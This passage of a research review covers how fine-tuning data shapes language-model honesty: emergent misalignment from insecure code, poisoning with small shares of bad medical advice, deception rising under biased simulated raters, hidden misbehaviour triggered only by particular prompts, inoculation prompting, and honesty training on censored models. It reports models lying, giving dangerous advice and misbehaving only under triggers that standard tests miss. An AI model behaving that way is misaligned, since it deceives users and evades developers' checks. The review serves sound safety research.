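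The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca, a now-obsolete chatbot from 2023, on most of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 164 questions, which concerned unrelated facts.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, automatic judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 9.8% | 6.7% |
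| TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| MS MARCO, a general question-answering set | 37.8% | 21.3% |

Training on ordinary trivia made Alpaca less truthful. Joshi and colleagues expected no benefit, because trivia questions rarely have a popular false answer, so the answers reveal little about the type of speaker who gave them. Their theory doesn't explain the drop, but Alpaca might have learned to answer questions without knowing the answers.

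Training on true answers may have improved TruthfulQA scores partly by teaching the model to answer "no", which is often correct on that benchmark. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a larger effect, lowering it to 30.7%. The theory also covers only falsehoods already in the pretraining text, not invented details such as the wizard's hidden cove.

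### From insecure code to lies

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not warn the user about them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in answer to factual questions, though none of this was in its training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers want.

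The original experiment had two controls. Models trained on secure code for the same requests didn't misbehave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Because the insecure code was identical, the prompt must have made the difference. A model that infers the type of speaker would treat slipping flaws into code differently from supplying them on request, since only the first suggests an untrustworthy speaker.

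This fits Joshi and colleagues' account but doesn't prove it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that some researchers attribute the spread to a misaligned character within the model, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process. They add that nobody has compared these explanations under the same conditions.

A high rate of general misbehaviour doesn't show that a model has become dishonest. Domingues and colleagues scored eight faults separately, including deception and hallucination, and left out test questions on the training data's subject. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different faults. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no spread of misbehaviour.

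*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on Ren and colleagues' MASK test from 56.3% to 46.2%. When the researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the original model, the score rose to 79.4%. The fine-tuned model had therefore evidently kept the distinction between honest and dishonest answers. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic model, which seemed to compute both the true and the false result before selecting one.

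The spread can also depend on trivial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

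### A hundred bad answers among ten thousand

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied dishonesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary demonstrations from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset and fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Llama's honesty scores on three parts of the MASK test, which pressure a model in different ways. A 1% share of bad advice is about a hundred answers.

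| Bad answers added | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| None (control) | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

Hu and colleagues' headline result, that 1% of bad data can reduce honesty by more than 20%, comes from Qwen. Its score for provided facts fell by 25% relative to the original model and by more than 30% relative to the control. For Llama, their text gives an 8% decline at the same share, but their table shows the 1% model scoring slightly above the original. The control is the better comparison because it isolates the effect of the bad answers, and Llama's score fell by about a fifth relative to it.

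Fine-tuning on the clean data alone raised one of Llama's scores by 15 points and lowered another by more than 40. Anyone who compared only the original and final models could easily mistake these effects of ordinary fine-tuning for effects of the bad answers.

A second test, DeceptionBench, measures how often a model's reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts it. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% for the control to 22.8% with 2% bad data and 26.3% with 20%. Llama's rate showed no steady trend. It was 25.7% for the control, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The test has only 180 questions, so a difference of four percentage points amounts to about seven answers.

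Training on more bad data had clearer effects on provided facts. Llama scored 34.3 after training only on badly wrong mathematics, compared with 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. It scored 38.0 after training on bad medical advice, compared with 55.1 after good advice. Models trained on bad data also became less willing to admit ignorance when a question had no answer.

Yet some disinformation scores moved the other way. Qwen3 32B scored 28 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 75.2 after fine-tuning on good medical advice and 100 after fine-tuning on very bad advice. Harmful medical advice seems unlikely to have made the model perfectly honest. Fine-tuning may instead have changed the form of its answers so that it no longer wrote the false articles the test asks for, although Hu and colleagues don't establish this. Either way, the results don't suggest that the model learned one norm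 of dishonesty and applied it everywhere.

### Users who reward the wrong answer

Hu and colleagues also tested whether dishonesty could arise without anyone writing bad answers. They had GPT-4o mini play people talking to an AI therapist, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start drinking again. Some of these simulated users were "benign" and others "biased", and all rated the replies. The researchers then trained Llama on the 10,000 of its own conversations that users rated highest.

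Llama's deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when a tenth of users were biased, 28.8% at a fifth, 33.5% at half and 36.5% when all were biased. Hu and colleagues emphasise that a tenth was enough to make the model more deceptive, but that increase amounts to about five answers. The rise at higher shares is more convincing.

Human reviewers of demonstrations could have a similar effect if they approve the answers they enjoy. Because real reviewers aren't asking for permission to drink and have guidelines to follow, the simulation doesn't show how strong this effect would be.

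### How far this applies to careless writers

Most of the bad examples in these experiments were machine-generated and deliberately bad, so the results are limited evidence about the effects of training on answers from people who hurry or guess. A careless writer gets some answers right and makes varied errors in the rest. The experimental datasets often contained only harmful answers, which more strongly indicate that the speaker is untrustworthy. The insecure-code controls also suggest that the apparent motive matters, and a wrong date looks more like a mistake than an attempt to mislead.

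Two results are reasons not to dismiss the experiments, though. Hu and colleagues' Llama scored 49.3 for provided facts after training on good financial advice, 21.2 after subtly wrong advice and 15.0 after severely wrong advice, so subtle errors caused most of the drop that blatant ones did. The examples also don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

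TruthfulQA's false answers are perhaps closest to a careless writer's errors, because people hold the misconceptions they express. But Joshi and colleagues trained on false answers alone, while even a poor set of demonstrations would contain many true ones. These experiments show that dishonesty can spread from one subject to another, but they can't be used to estimate how much dishonesty a given number of human errors would cause.

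Mixing in good data may also hide the problem from a developer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none for a road trip. In another test, the training data were 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in standard tests but reached 22.3% when the model was told to answer in a code-like template.

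If one supplier's writers are careless and their work has a recognisable format or topic, a model could learn to be careless only with that format or topic. General tests of truthfulness would probably miss this, so a developer would also need to test the model on prompts that resemble each supplier's work.

### Asking for the fault in advance

Two papers published in October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a way to limit the spread without changing the answers. During training, the researchers added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removed that instruction when they tested the model.

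Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless example, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

The way fine-tuning works suggests why. Training pushes up the score of each word in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, so training should change the model's general behaviour much less. Tan and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that an expected trait puts less pressure on the model to change.

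The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from answers that exploited how they were graded, and from the odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow task. The instruction's meaning mattered, because a similarly worded one that didn't mention flaws in the code didn't reduce the misalignment.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, ran a test closer to honesty. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which the assistant praised a user's solution to a mathematics problem. The user was always right in training, so the model learned to agree even with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

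They also found a way to choose an instruction before training. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour in the original model, the better it generally worked as an inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. The method failed with a model that didn't yet follow instructions.

Inoculation, which means training a model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, can leave behaviour that some prompts still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers to trivia. When they repeated the instruction in testing, 21.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a separate test with insecure code, the prompts that could trigger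 misalignment in inoculated models included even "You are a truthful assistant." Human-written answers also come from outside the model, so training on them may carry the higher risk of misalignment.

### Recording what writers were told

These experiments suggest that developers could change what a model learns by including the writer's role or instructions in the training prompt. This is an inference, since no published study seems to have tested whether doing so changes the honesty a model learns from human-written demonstrations.

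Wichers and colleagues came closest to using ordinary human writing, training a model on about 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried in training, such as a request for a mean and disrespectful response, made the model less abusive than the baseline, which added a safety instruction only in testing. This result concerns toxicity, not honesty. Dziri and colleagues did something similar in principle when they attached control labels to the wizards' replies, which made T5 somewhat more faithful. However, those labels described each reply, not what its writer had been told.

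Copying the original instructions might not be enough, because the wizards were told to be fun and engaging, which doesn't clearly call for invented hobbies. A developer could check by giving the untrained model those instructions and asking whether it surfs. If it doesn't claim to, the instructions would probably give little protection, and "Reply as a person with hobbies and experiences of your own" might work better. The same reasoning applies to persona, bargaining and persuasion data, where the writer's character or goal explains statements that would otherwise look like the assistant's own.

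A writer's name or number would help only if the model already associated it with certain habits. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then trained it on answers written in capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than one that mentioned capitals.

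To test the idea, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same wizards' replies, one with no added instruction, one with an accurate description of the wizard's role, and one with an irrelevant instruction of similar length. They would then ask each copy about its life, both neutrally and after a request for a fun chat, because a request that resembles the recorded role could bring back the invented hobbies.

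### Teaching honesty on unrelated subjects

Honesty might also spread from one subject to another. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) looked for this in Chinese models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have learned facts that their usual answers leave out or misstate.

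The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on conversations unrelated to these subjects. In a typical example, a hidden instruction tells the assistant to play down safety problems with cars, and the assistant misleads a driver whose brakes are grinding. The user then asks whether the previous answer was honest, and the assistant admits it wasn't. Training used only the honest final reply.

The models became more truthful about the censored subjects. Over ten attempts at each of 90 questions, the smaller model's answers contained 26% of the relevant facts before honesty training and 73% after. The honesty training data contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

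But ordinary demonstrations from Alpaca, which Casademunt and colleagues used as a control, also made the models more truthful. Fine-tuning of any kind may have weakened the censorship, or ordinary helpful answers may encourage honesty. Alpaca's original answers might also have moved the models away from the values they learned in China.

The researchers kept Alpaca's questions but had DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, write new answers, and the benefit disappeared. They report in the main text that honesty scores fell, but in the appendix they describe the scores as similar to the baseline. Either way, the benefit depended on something about the original answers, though the test doesn't show whether that was their values, their style or something else.

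Honesty data generated by the Qwen models generally worked better than data from Anthropic's Claude, so Western values can't be the whole explanation. The comparisons between datasets used only ten development questions, so small differences mean little. The honesty score measured the accuracy and completeness of answers, which is a reasonable guide to honesty only where the model knows the facts.

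A developer testing a new honesty protocol needs more than an untrained model for comparison. A better control would be a copy trained on the same questions with ordinary answers from the same writers, because changing the writers can alter a model's honesty even when nobody has mentioned honesty to them.
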